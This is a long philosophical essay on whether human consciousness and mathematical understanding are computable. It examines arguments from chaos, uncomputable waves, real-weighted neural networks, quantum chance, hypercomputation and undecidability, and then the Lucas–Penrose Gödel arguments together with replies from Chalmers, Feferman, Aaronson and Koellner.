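Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith use obstacles of this kind to argue against human-level machine intelligence. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they say that a machine can at best partially emulate the human mind and body, just as a forecast partially emulates the weather. Campero and colleagues describe a version of the argument that concerns consciousness. It holds that consciousness depends on chaotic coupling between brain, body and environment, whereas engineers design digital computers to suppress chaos. They classify it among the arguments that consciousness is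 strictly non-computable.

That classification makes the argument stronger than Landgrebe and Smith now intend. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they claim that nobody can obtain a complex system's equations, parameters and starting conditions, and they write that they do not claim its dynamics are uncomputable once known. For a brain, obtaining this information would mean specifying the state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information.

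They also stress that brains and their environments are non-ergodic, which means that an average over many cases can differ from what happens in a single case over time. In an example they borrow from economics, each round of a gamble multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who wins one round and loses the next has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times the original sum. If everyone starts with £100, the average after 100 rounds is about £13,000, while the typical player has about 52p. This shows how a program trained on averages from past data could go badly wrong about an individual case. It doesn't show that anything is uncomputable, since both figures are easy to calculate.

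Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, grants for the sake of argument that no model could reproduce a particular brain exactly, but replies that a simulation need not do so to be a mind of the same kind. Forecasters cannot say far in advance which houses a hurricane will hit, but they can simulate one that behaves like a typical hurricane. Similarly, a simulation of Simon might decide a hard choice differently from him and still have human-level intelligence. He compares such a simulation to the drum machines of the 1980s, which made music without reproducing every nuance of a human drummer. He adds that artificial networks are also sensitive to small differences, since a slightly stronger link between two artificial neurons could tip a decision and change everything that follows.

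Simon's article is about intelligence, and he leaves open whether a computer can have the features that make humans intelligent. But his distinction seems to apply to consciousness too. He cites evidence that the cortex may be chaotic, or weakly chaotic, in some cases. If so, one neuron firing a millisecond later this morning might have led you to think about something else by now, but you would hardly be less conscious. Landgrebe and Smith object that even an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one of its possible courses. That seriously limits forecasting, but a conscious person also follows only one course.

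### A wave that starts computable and ends uncomputable

With chaos, a machine that receives enough starting digits can always calculate the result. In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found a case that looks worse for the physical Church–Turing thesis. A wave starts in a computable state, obeys an ordinary law of physics, and reaches a state that is not computable. The law is the wave equation, which describes sound in still air, among other things:

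∂²u/∂t² = ∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y² + ∂²u/∂z².

Here u is the height of the wave at each point and time, in units where the wave travels at speed 1. The wave starts at rest with shape f at time 0.

A simplified example shows where the uncomputable number comes from. Let f depend only on the distance r from a central point. The equation then gives the height at the centre at time t as

u(0, t) = f(t) + t f′(t),

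where f′ is the slope of f. At time 1 the centre receives the part of the wave that started at distance 1, and the result depends on how steep that part was as well as how high.

Now let a program run all the numbered pairs from the halting problem in turn, a few steps at a time, and write down the number of each pair that stops. Call the *n*th number on its list a(n). Near r = 1, let the starting wave be the sum, over all n, of the ripples

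2^(−a(n)) × 4^(−n) × sin(4ⁿ(r − 1)).

Ripple n is less than 4^(−n) high, so a machine can calculate f to any required precision by adding up enough ripples. But the ripples get narrower as fast as they get lower, and at r = 1 the slope of ripple n is 2^(−a(n)). Since every ripple has height 0 there, the height at the centre at time 1 is the sum of all these slopes:

u(0, 1) = 2^(−a(1)) + 2^(−a(2)) + 2^(−a(3)) + …

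This number is the uncomputable number h, which in binary has a 1 in place *k* exactly when pair *k* stops. A machine can add any finite number of terms, but it cannot determine how close the sum is to h, because pair 3 might stop only after a billion years and add another eighth.

*On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability of solutions* (2022) gives a theorem in which a wave starts out computable, but its height at one point at time 2π is not a computable number. *Algorithmic Information Theoretic Issues in Quantum Mechanics* derives the Pour-El and Richards result from a more general theorem. Under certain technical conditions, a linear process turns every computable state into a computable state exactly when there is a limit to how much it can magnify a state's size. If size means height, the wave equation has no such limit. For example, a ripple one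 millionth high can be steep enough to produce a wave of height 1 at the centre.

Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong showed in 2002 that the result depends on when two waves count as close. *Comparing representations for function spaces in computable analysis* (2015) describes their resolution as choosing function spaces in which a machine can compute the solution. If waves count as close when their heights are close, a tiny change at the start can make a large difference later. If their slopes must also be close, a small enough change at the start makes only a small difference later, and a machine that receives the starting wave's heights and slopes can calculate the later wave. But by this measure the starting wave in the example is already uncomputable, because no machine can calculate its slope at r = 1.

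Weihrauch (2000), in *non-computable waves*, considers whether anyone could use such a wave to build a computer that beats a Turing machine. The experimenter would have to produce the starting wave exactly. This requires guaranteeing infinitely many of its properties, but measurement can guarantee only finitely many. Matching the starting wave's height more and more closely would not help, because the waves that these approximations produce need not converge on the right one. Matching its slopes as well would solve that problem, but no machine can calculate the slopes for the experimenter. Weihrauch concludes that such a computer is very unlikely to be possible, even under very idealised assumptions about measurement.

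The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky, whose objections Copeland and Shagrir report, doubted that such a complicated starting wave would ever arise naturally. The doubt is stronger for real air. If r is in metres, the twentieth ripple in the example already has a wavelength shorter than an atom, and air is not continuous at that scale. Pitowsky did think the result shows that physical processes need not preserve computability. The physical thesis therefore does not follow merely from the fact that a law has a computable formula. However, the result gives no reason to expect such waves in the brain.

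### Networks with infinitely precise weights

A physical system might also contain an uncomputable number. In the 1990s the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann, partly with the mathematician Eduardo Sontag, studied artificial neural networks whose connection strengths, or weights, can be any real numbers. If the weights are all fractions, the networks can compute only what a Turing machine can. With suitable real weights and enough time, they can compute functions that no Turing machine can.

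The extra power comes from the digits of the weights. A single weight w can hold an infinite version of the table of ready-made answers. Suppose its base-4 digits encode the answers to the halting problem, with 1 for each pair that runs forever and 3 for each pair that stops. If the first digit is 1, w is at most 1/2, and if it is 3, w is at least 3/4. The network can therefore read the first digit, multiply w by 4, subtract the digit, and read the next one in the same way.

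Now suppose that w is wrong by 0.001. Each multiplication quadruples the error, so after four multiplications it is 0.256, which is larger than the gap between 1/2 and 3/4. The network can therefore read four answers reliably but not the fifth. To read a hundred answers, it would need w to be accurate to within about 3 × 10^(−61).

In 1998 Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved a much more general result. Under broad assumptions about the noise, if any amount of it disturbs the network at every step and the answers must still be reliable, the network can do no more than a finite automaton, which is a machine with a fixed, finite memory. A finite automaton is weaker than a Turing machine, so noise removes more computing power than the real weights had added.

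This result also limits how much support position C gets from the fact that neurons use continuous quantities. Campero and colleagues report evidence that some functions of neurons depend on analog features such as the exact timing of their signals. They leave open whether brains compute anything that digital computers cannot, and whether consciousness would need it. But timing can matter without having to be infinitely precise. If a microsecond makes a difference and a trillionth of a microsecond does not, a digital simulation can use time steps short enough to capture the effect. Someone could still insist that consciousness needs a physically continuous process, but that would support position B, since a computer could calculate the process to any required precision.

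### Quantum chance and the cost of simulation

Quantum mechanics seems to produce uncomputable results without requiring infinite precision. A detector may record 0 or 1 with equal probability, and nothing in the standard theory determines which it records. The logician Alonzo Church showed in 1940 that no infinite, genuinely random sequence is computable. Copeland and Shagrir conclude that the bold thesis is false if the universe can produce an unlimited number of random digits, but they say nobody knows whether it can.

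This would refute the thesis as literally stated, but it would not establish what Penrose wants to show. A computer can calculate the probabilities that quantum theory predicts. With a source of random digits, it can also produce results with the same statistics, as in the example of the entangled particles. Its sequence of results will differ from the original, as would the sequence from a second pair of particles.

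Random digits do not help solve the halting problem either. Suppose a machine that tosses coins could give the right answer for every pair of program and input with a probability above one half. An ordinary Turing machine could then work through the possible sequences of tosses, add up the probabilities of those leading to each answer, and stop as soon as one answer's total exceeded one half. That would solve the halting problem without any coins, which is impossible. So a brain that only added chance to a computation could not reliably do anything noncomputable.

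The memory needed to simulate a quantum system is a more practical problem. A straightforward simulation of n particles that each have two basic states stores 2ⁿ numbers. The entangled pair needs only four, but 50 particles need about 10¹⁵ and 300 need about 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For 10²⁶ particles, Landgrebe and Smith's estimate for a brain, 2ⁿ has about 3 × 10²⁵ digits.

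A Turing machine has an endless tape and unlimited time, so none of these numbers makes the calculation impossible in principle. Weihrauch also reports a proof by Zhong that a Turing machine can calculate the future state of a single quantum particle under an external force, if one defines computability in a way closely related to measurement. The amount of computation required would matter to engineers if consciousness depended on quantum detail throughout the brain. Campero and colleagues treat this as a separate and weaker objection, on which consciousness would be computable in principle but would need more computing resources than a real digital computer could provide.

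### Endless computations and endless futures

The equations of general relativity allow some spacetimes in which a traveller's endless lifetime lies entirely within an observer's finite past. Copeland and Shagrir describe how two linked computers could use this to solve the halting problem. The observer's computer displays 0, for "never stops", and sends the program and its input to the traveller's computer. The traveller's computer runs the program, forever if necessary, and sends a signal back only if the program stops. If the signal arrives, the observer's computer changes the 0 to a 1. After an hour of the observer's time, the displayed answer is correct.

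István Németi and colleagues have suggested that such a machine could work near a huge, slowly rotating black hole, and even that humans might build one some day. Others have pointed out that the signal might gain so much energy that it destroys the receiver, and that an endless computation seems to need unlimited memory. Németi and others have proposed answers to both problems. If the machine is possible, the physical Church–Turing thesis is false. But that would have no bearing on brains, which don't have an eternity of computation in their past.

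Other results concern whether a system will ever do something, given unlimited time. Cristopher Moore described an idealised particle that bounces between mirrors inside a square. The particle's position encodes the state of a Turing machine. A computer can follow the particle from one bounce to the next, but no algorithm can determine in general whether the particle will ever enter a certain region, because that would reveal whether the encoded program ever stops. The example also depends on precision that real mirrors may not have, since an error in the particle's position doubles with every round.

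The best-known result of this kind concerns the spectral gap. A quantum material has a lowest possible energy. If the next possible energy is a definite distance above it, the material is gapped, and if the energies continue upwards without a break, it is gapless. The difference affects the material's properties. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf published a proof that no single algorithm can determine whether every such material is gapped or gapless from a description of its local interactions. They constructed an infinite family of two-dimensional lattices of atoms in which the answer depends on whether a Turing machine stops.

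A finite lattice may look gapless at every size a physicist tries and become gapped at some larger size. The proof also implies that no algorithm can calculate, in general, the size at which this happens. Copeland and Shagrir see this as a possible counterexample to the super-bold thesis, but note that Cubitt and colleagues call their model highly artificial. It is not a counterexample to the bold thesis, because the possible energies of a lattice of any particular size come from a finite table of numbers, and a computer can calculate them as precisely as anyone wants. A brain also has a particular size, so an argument from the spectral gap to position C would have to show that a brain's next state depends on what would happen in infinitely many larger systems.

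### Could undecidability rule out a simulated universe?

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, draw a much stronger conclusion. They argue that undecidability makes it impossible for our universe to be a computer simulation. If so, no computer could simulate everything in it, and brains might be among the exceptions. Their argument runs as follows:

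1. A complete theory of quantum gravity would be a formal system, with a finite list of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems. It would be consistent and able to express arithmetic.
2. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any such system has true statements that it cannot prove.
3. Some of these statements correspond to physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole.
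4. A full account of the universe therefore needs a non-algorithmic addition, a "truth predicate" that certifies the truths the system cannot prove.
5. Every simulation is algorithmic, so it would leave out whatever this addition supplies.

Faizal and colleagues support their argument partly with the spectral gap. Another example is whether a system of many particles will reach thermal equilibrium, which is also undecidable in general. They think the truth predicate is as much a part of nature as the geometry of spacetime, and they connect it with Penrose's view that mathematicians can see truths that no computer can prove.

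Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, objects that they confuse proving things about a system with running it. He uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and all other cells die or stay dead. No algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down, but a laptop can easily calculate the next step, which doesn't depend on the answer. Redden says that to show our universe cannot be simulated, one would need a physical process that does depend on the answer to an undecidable question, as Penrose's toy universe does.

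In his comment, a short preprint, the independent author Redden says that nobody has shown a device more powerful than a Turing machine to be physically realisable "due to the Church-Turing thesis". This claim is weak because, as explained earlier, the thesis does not cover physical devices. His main objection, which does not depend on this claim, is to the step from unprovable statements to physical facts. Gödel's theorem guarantees unprovable statements about whole numbers, but Faizal and colleagues give no example of a black hole whose state depends on one. They also define the truth predicate as something no algorithm can reproduce. If nature contained it, a simulation would leave something out, but the spectral gap does not show that nature contains it, since the gap of every finite lattice can be calculated without it.

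### What a warm, noisy brain would need

Continuous quantities could make a brain uncomputable only if the brain responded to digits that noise does not obscure. Random thermal motion makes the voltage across a capacitance C fluctuate by about √(kT/C), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. For a neuron at body temperature with a capacitance of about 10^(−10) farads, the fluctuation is about 6.5 millionths of a volt. The neuron's voltage varies over a range of about a tenth of a volt, so at any moment noise obscures all but about the first four decimal digits of its position in that range. Ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through the membrane, add more noise by opening and closing at random. Such a voltage could not hold an infinitely precise weight of Siegelmann's kind, though this does not settle whether a brain as a whole has a complete finite description.

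In the earlier example, chaos gave the 46th decimal place a noticeable effect after 100 seconds. An uncomputable number in the later decimal places of a neuron's voltage could therefore eventually change what a person says. But chaos also amplifies thermal noise, which is much larger to begin with and would change the person's words long before the 46th digit could. Unless something had arranged the later digits in advance, they would not contain answers to the halting problem or to anything else. They would affect the brain as chance does, and a simulation could replace them with random digits that have the same statistics.

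The other candidates would require equally unlikely things of a brain. A wave like Pour-El and Richards's would need ripples finer than atoms, in exactly the right pattern. Questions about an infinite future could matter only if the brain's present activity depended on the answers, and a person's conscious life is finite. Quantum effects could make a brain hard to simulate, but it would still be computable.

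Position C therefore needs a physical process whose effects are large enough to change how neurons behave despite the noise and follow a pattern that is neither computable nor random. Known physics does not rule out such a process, but none of these candidates supplies one. Penrose's own candidate is objective reduction, a process he proposes in which gravity collapses quantum superpositions. His main reason for thinking that brains need something of the kind comes from mathematical logic.

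## Does Gödel's theorem show that human understanding is not computation?

Penrose learned the details of Gödel's theorem in 1952–53, when he was a graduate student in algebraic geometry at Cambridge and sat in on a course in mathematical logic. He recalls that until then his views had been close to what people now call strong AI, and that what he had heard about Gödel made him worry that some mathematical truths might lie beyond human reason. The course persuaded him that people can go beyond any fixed system of rules, as long as they trust the rules. He concluded that human understanding could not be computation.

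If Penrose is right, positions A and B are both false, because both allow a computer to simulate everything the brain does. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas published a well-known version of the argument in 1961, before Penrose's books. *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that if Lucas is right, no machine could have all the cognitive abilities of a human being. Extending this conclusion from abilities to experience takes a further argument.

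### Gödel's two theorems

A formal system derives its theorems from axioms by mechanical rules, so a computer can check any proof in it. Peano arithmetic, a standard example, has axioms about adding and multiplying whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and it is sound if everything it proves is true.

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published two theorems about formal systems that include a modest amount of arithmetic. He gave every formula and proof in such a system a number, which turned claims about proofs into claims about numbers. For any such system F, he could then construct a statement about whole numbers, G(F), that is true exactly when F contains no proof of G(F).

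Suppose F proves G(F). This proof can be checked step by step within F, so F also proves that G(F) has a proof, which amounts to the opposite of G(F). F would then be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it contains no proof of G(F), and G(F) is true. This is the main part of the first incompleteness theorem. If we assume something slightly stronger than consistency, F cannot prove the opposite of G(F) either.

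The reasoning in the last paragraph is simple enough to formalize in F, so F can prove "if F is consistent, then G(F)". If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G(F), which is impossible if F is consistent. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, which is the second incompleteness theorem.

Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, adds the mathematician David Hilbert's observation that if a consistent system proves that a computation never stops, the computation really never stops. If F wrongly proved this of some computation, the computation would stop after some number of steps, F could prove that by going through those steps, and F would contradict itself. G(F) is a statement of this kind, since it claims that a search through all of F's proofs for a proof of G(F) never stops.

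Outside this class, a consistent system can prove falsehoods. For example, if F is consistent, then the system formed by adding the negation of G(F) as an axiom is also consistent, although the new axiom is false.

### Lucas's game

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argues that every machine corresponds to a formal system. A machine has a finite number of parts, so it has a finite number of built-in assumptions and types of operation. Someone with enough paper could write the assumptions down as axioms and the operations as rules.

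Lucas then imagines a game against a mechanist, someone who thinks minds are machines. The mechanist describes a particular machine, and Lucas constructs the Gödel statement of the corresponding system. The machine cannot produce this statement as true, but Lucas can see that it is true, so the machine is not a complete model of his mind.

The mechanist can add the machine's Gödel statement to it as a new axiom, but the new machine has a Gödel statement of its own. Programming the machine to add such statements forever doesn't help, because a finite rule generates them and Lucas can apply Gödel's method to the machine that includes the rule. Turing had objected that somebody who beats one machine has not beaten all machines at once. Lucas replies that he does not have to beat them all at once, because the mechanist claims that a single machine can match the mind.

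In 1960 the philosopher Hilary Putnam had already identified a gap in arguments of this kind. Gödel's proof gives Lucas only the conditional "if F is consistent, then G(F)", and the machine can prove this conditional too. To assert G(F) itself, Lucas must know that F is consistent.

It can be very hard to know whether a system is consistent. In 1961 nobody had proved Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose the mechanist had offered Lucas a machine that used Peano arithmetic with this conjecture as an extra axiom. If the conjecture is false, Peano arithmetic can confirm a counterexample by checking a finite number of sums, so the system is inconsistent. If it is true, all the axioms are true and the system is consistent. To see that this machine's Gödel statement was true, Lucas would have had to settle Goldbach's conjecture.

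Lucas concedes that nobody can give an absolute proof of a machine's consistency, and that at best we can say the machine is consistent if we are. His argument therefore requires that we are consistent and can know it. *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), an early reply that borrowed the title of Lucas's paper, objects that "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" cannot settle whether minds are machines, though it does not claim that they are.

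### Penrose's procedure A

Lucas could have used Turing's theorem about the halting problem, which is easier to prove and applies directly to machines. In a retrospective article, *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) explains that he chose Gödel's theorem because it gave him something more. Penrose uses Turing's version in *Shadows of the Mind*.

Number all the programs that take one number as input, and let C_q(n) be the computation that program q carries out on input n. Suppose that a procedure A contains every method mathematicians have for establishing that a computation never stops. Given q and n, A stops if it has established that C_q(n) never stops. Otherwise A runs forever. Suppose also that A is sound, so that it never stops by mistake. Penrose then argues as follows:

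1. Use A only on cases where the program and the input have the same number n. The computation A(n, n) depends on a single number.
2. The list includes every computation that depends on a single number, so it includes this one. For some number k, C_k(n) is the same computation as A(n, n), whatever n is.
3. Let n be k. Then C_k(k) is the same computation as A(k, k).
4. If A(k, k) stopped, then C_k(k) would never stop, because A is sound. But they are the same computation, so this is impossible.
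5. So A(k, k) never stops, and neither does C_k(k).
6. We have just established that C_k(k) never stops, and A cannot establish it. So A does not contain all our methods.

Suppose, for example, that A reads the text of program q, stops if the text contains no "stop" instruction, and otherwise loops forever. This A is sound, because a program without a "stop" instruction cannot stop. Program k is A used on cases where the two numbers match, so its text contains a "stop" instruction, and A loops forever when it reads program k. C_k(k) therefore never stops, but A cannot establish this. We can see it only because A is simple enough for us to check that it is sound.

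Feferman, a logician at Stanford, confirms that the theorem in the first five steps is correct. He also lists technical mistakes in Penrose's discussion of Gödel, which Penrose accepted, but he does not think they undermine the argument by themselves. Feferman already found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he says Penrose's argument did not strengthen this conviction.

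Step 6 requires us to know that A is sound. Penrose therefore claims only that mathematicians do not find truths by using an algorithm that they can know to be sound. None of the nine critics to whom he replied in 1996 disputed this conclusion. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, explicitly accepts it and considers it no threat to artificial intelligence. To show that human understanding is not computation, Penrose also has to rule out that mathematicians use an unsound algorithm, or a sound one that they cannot know to be sound.

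### Are we consistent?

Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that human beings are machines, but inconsistent ones. Gödel's theorem does not limit an inconsistent system, because such a system can prove anything, including its own Gödel statement. For example, if a system proves both p and not-p, it can derive "p or the Moon is made of cheese" from p, and then use not-p to derive "the Moon is made of cheese".

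Lucas replies that people do contradict themselves, but by mistake, much as a machine occasionally malfunctions. When they notice a contradiction, they withdraw part of it, and they are not willing to assert just anything. He also considers a machine whose rules are inconsistent but which avoids producing contradictions, for instance by rejecting the longer of two proofs with opposite conclusions. He objects that such a machine would accept a form of argument on one occasion and reject it on another without good reason, which is not how rational people think.

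Penrose also treats errors as irrelevant, since mathematicians can correct them. He is concerned with what people can establish in principle, and only with statements that some computation never stops. He warns that anyone who thinks mathematical reasoning is unsound even in this ideal sense is attacking the basis of nearly all science.

The computer scientist Aaronson points out in *PHYS771 Lecture 10.5* that seeing the truth of G(F) amounts to seeing that F is consistent, and asks which systems people can see to be consistent. In *Can computers become conscious?*, a 2016 talk replying to Penrose, he says he is very confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation for mathematics, also seems consistent to him, but he has no idea whether it would remain so with an added axiom asserting that a certain enormous kind of infinity exists. He makes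 these judgements by trial and error, and Gödel's theorem does not prevent a computer program from doing the same. People are fallible, so there is no reason to require a machine to be infallible. Turing gave essentially this answer in 1950.

A single fallible program can eventually answer correctly whether any given computation stops. Every sound formal system, by contrast, leaves some computation that never stops without a proof of that fact. The program first answers "never stops" and then runs the computation. If the computation stops, the program changes its answer to "stops". Its first answer will often be wrong, but it changes its answer at most once. However, the program never indicates which of its "never stops" answers are final.

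Lucas discusses a similar idea from the logician Hartley Rogers, whose machine would adopt unproved conjectures as axioms and drop them if they led to a contradiction. He answers that such a machine still follows definite rules, so Gödel's method applies to it. But the method works on statements that a machine asserts and never takes back. No program could print an error-free list of the answers that the revising machine finally settles on.

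Penrose allows that real mathematicians fall short of the ideal, but he asks his critics how mathematicians could come closer to a noncomputational standard of truth if they were only computers. The revising program does so by ordinary computable steps. Penrose could reply that a proof is more than a guess that has survived so far, and this seems right for ordinary proofs. But it is less clear for the belief that a powerful system is consistent, which we need in order to see that its Gödel statement is true.

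Chalmers does not want to answer Penrose by appealing to human error. If the assumption that human reasoning is sound were the only flaw in Penrose's argument, he says, no sound formal system could match our arithmetical abilities, and our mistakes would be essential to them. He finds this implausible, so he assumes that our underlying reasoning is sound and looks for another flaw.

### Could we know which program we are?

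If our reasoning is sound and computational, some sound formal system F captures it. Chalmers reconstructs what Penrose would need in order to reach a contradiction:

1. We know that we are sound.
2. We know that F captures our reasoning.
3. So we know that F is sound.

We could then derive G(F), which F cannot prove. But the second premise is implausible. Nobody can tell by introspection which formal system they are. A neuroscientist might one day find out by studying brains, but that discovery would rest on observations that are not part of F. If we learned in this way that F is sound, there would be no contradiction in our knowing more than F can prove.

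The philosopher Paul Benacerraf made a similar point against Lucas in 1967. He thought that Gödel's theorems are consistent with our being Turing machines, as long as we cannot find out which machines we are.

Penrose argues that we could recognise F as sound just by studying it. He reasons that mathematicians would hardly rely on F's axioms and rules of inference if they found them fundamentally dubious. Chalmers objects that F might be a program that simulates a whole brain, takes in a statement and eventually prints "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the program. We might use them every day and still be unable to tell by studying them that they are valid.

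One of Penrose's replies is that mathematicians are doing what they think they are doing, not unknowingly following an algorithm they could not understand. Mathematicians can explain their reasons to one another, so their shared methods should be knowable. This describes everyday proofs well, and Chalmers agrees that we can see everyday methods are sound. But he thinks the difficulty arises when people repeatedly add consistency statements to a system.

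Feferman describes Turing's 1939 proof that if one starts from Peano arithmetic and keeps adding consistency statements through suitable infinite sequences of stages, one can eventually prove every true statement of the form "this computation never stops". But no algorithm can carry out the whole process, because no general method can recognise all the legitimate stages. Human mathematicians can recognise many of the earlier ones. Penrose's argument requires people to have an ability that no program has, and their success with these stages does not show that they have it.

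Another reply is that evolution could not have produced such an algorithm, because the algorithm would have to handle mathematics far more subtle than anything our remote ancestors needed. Penrose thinks that natural selection favoured a general ability to understand, which people later applied to mathematics. Aaronson reports that in 2016 Penrose proposed to rely on this argument instead of Gödel's theorem. Aaronson answers that claims that something could not have evolved have a poor record in biology. The argument also assumes that a general ability to understand is not an algorithm. But a learning algorithm that improves with experience can be general too, and whether understanding is such an algorithm is the point in dispute.

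Penrose discusses such procedures, partly because the philosopher Daniel Dennett had suggested that brains use them. He imagines engineers who build mathematical robots using artificial neural networks, random inputs and simulated evolution. The robots might be too complicated for anyone to understand, but the engineers would know how they had produced them. He argues that the engineers could in principle simulate the whole process and so obtain a formal system that contains everything the robots assert with complete confidence. He also argues that computational checks could remove the robots' remaining errors.

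This answers the objection that nobody could ever write F down. But someone can know how a reasoner came about without knowing that everything it asserts is true, just as someone can know how a mathematician was educated without knowing that her theorems are correct. To get a contradiction, Penrose needs the robots to trust their own reasoning.

### Supposing "I am F"

Self-trust is also central to another argument in *Shadows of the Mind*. Penrose regards it as the book's main new argument about logic, and most of his critics missed it. *Non-computability of Human Intelligence* (Savelyev, 2018), a later defence of a related view, shows why a simpler version fails. An experimenter gives a mathematician, Emma, the description of a program T and tells her that T prints exactly what she prints. Emma reasons that she is sound, so T is sound, so its Gödel statement G(T) is true. She still shouldn't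 print G(T), because she has only the experimenter's word that T matches her. If she doesn't print it, she and T behave alike, and there is no contradiction.

Penrose avoids this by letting the mathematician reason from a supposition. In his argument, "I am F" is short for "F contains every method of proof that human beings could ever use". Emma reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that I am F. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
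2. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". On my supposition this axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
3. So G(F′) is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just derived G(F′) from the supposition that I am F. F′ contains that supposition and all my methods, so F′ can prove G(F′).
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning works for every other formal system.

Emma never has to examine F to find it sound, or to know that she is F. Chalmers considers this argument much more challenging than the earlier ones. He thinks it strictly shows only that Emma cannot know she is F, but even that would mean that scientists could never discover which system captures our reasoning. Penrose replies that Emma only needs to suppose that she is F, which would make the conclusion even stronger.

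Chalmers, who credits the idea to Daryl McCullough, thinks the trouble comes from Emma's belief in her own soundness. He shows that this belief can lead to a contradiction even if she is not a computer. Using Gödel's method, construct a statement S that is equivalent to "Emma does not believe S". Assume that Emma knows some simple facts about her beliefs: that she believes what follows from them by elementary logic, and that whenever she believes something, she also believes that she believes it. Assume also that she is certain that she does not believe any contradiction. She can then reason:

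1. If I believed S, I would also believe that I do not believe S, because that is what S amounts to.
2. I would also believe that I do believe S. So I would believe a contradiction.
3. I do not believe any contradiction. So I do not believe S.
4. But "I do not believe S" is equivalent to S. So S is true.

Emma now believes S, and by her first two steps she believes a contradiction. This argument does not use the premise that a program can calculate her beliefs. Chalmers concludes that Penrose blames the wrong assumption, and that we may be sound but cannot be unassailably certain of it.

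Penrose replies that the contradiction arises only if Emma may assert anything. He limits her to asserting that particular computations do or do not stop, and S need not be such a statement. He imagines a being that asserts that a computation never stops exactly when this is true. It can also think privately that all its assertions are true, and no contradiction follows.

This example shows that trusting oneself does not always lead to contradiction. But the being in the example is not a computer, and the problem still arises for computers. If Emma is F, then "F never proves that 0 = 1" is a claim that a computation never stops, so she is allowed to assert it. Gödel's second theorem implies that F cannot prove this claim unless F is inconsistent. So Emma cannot both be a sound program F and prove, from the supposition that she is F, that her methods are consistent.

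Penrose concludes that Emma is not a program, while Chalmers would instead give up the claim that she is certain she is sound. Penrose's reason is that mathematicians trust their methods of proof, and that using them would otherwise make no sense. But mathematicians can trust their methods without that trust being one of the methods. The author of a history book may stand by every sentence in it and still admit in the preface that it probably contains a mistake. Similarly, if Emma learned that she was F, she could be confident that F is sound because of its long record of success, and so be confident that G(F) is true, without having a proof of either. Chalmers's response therefore seems at least as reasonable as Penrose's.

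Lucas considered and rejected this kind of modesty in 1961. He held that a mind can reasonably assert its own consistency by informal arguments that no formal system captures, and that it has to assume its consistency to think at all. But needing to assume something does not mean we know it. It is also unclear that computers cannot make such informal arguments, unless we already accept that minds are not machines.

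### Gödel's either–or

Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion. In a 1951 lecture, he said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human mind could solve, or both.

His reasoning can be put in terms of computations that never stop. Suppose some machine T produces exactly the truths about such computations that humans could ever prove. T is then sound, so it has a true Gödel statement that it does not produce, and that humans could therefore never prove. They could not soundly prove its opposite either, because the opposite is false. So if a machine matches the human mind in this area, there is a question that humans can never answer. Such a question can also be expressed as whether a certain equation has a solution in whole numbers.

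Gödel thought that the mind surpasses machines, but he did not claim that his theorems proved it. Penrose reports that Gödel could not rule out a machine like T, which would be sound although no human could see that it was. People might even discover such a machine by experience. Penrose calls this possibility very far-fetched but concedes that it is not illogical. His first argument therefore relies on a judgement of plausibility as well as on the theorem. That judgement is hard to share without an independent reason to think that humans could answer every question of this kind.

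The philosopher Peter Koellner made the dispute more precise in two papers published in 2018. In the first he drew on results by the logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson, who studied an idealised mathematician. Everything she knows is true, and she knows this. The rules for her knowledge do not allow self-referring statements such as S, so she avoids Chalmers's contradiction. Gödel's either–or conclusion can be proved from these rules. Supposing that she knows which machine she is leads to a contradiction, but she could consistently be a machine and even know that she is one.

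These results support Benacerraf's reading of Gödel while granting Lucas and Penrose that the mathematician knows her knowledge is sound. In his second paper, Koellner examines Penrose's "I am F" argument with more flexible rules for truth and provability, and concludes that it fails too. Most logicians and philosophers who have studied the Lucas–Penrose arguments also reject them, though they disagree about which premise is at fault.

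### From mathematical insight to consciousness

Even a successful Gödel argument would show only that mathematical understanding is not computable. Penrose believes that other aspects of consciousness, such as the experience of colour, also need noncomputable ingredients, but he acknowledges that he has been able to argue for them only in the case of understanding. He concentrates on understanding because it visibly affects behaviour. His example is a set of chess problems by William Hartston and David Norwood, some easy for people and hard for computers, and others the reverse. At the time, the results separated people from computers almost completely. This was evidence about how those programs played, but it did not show that no program could do better.

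Most conscious experience has little to do with mathematical proof. A baby with an earache is conscious without understanding anything about formal systems. If the baby's pain involves the same physical process as Penrose's insight into Gödel's theorem, a theory of the insight might also help explain the pain. But the theorem doesn't imply that they share a process. Mathematicians might use a noncomputable process while pain depends on a different, computable one.

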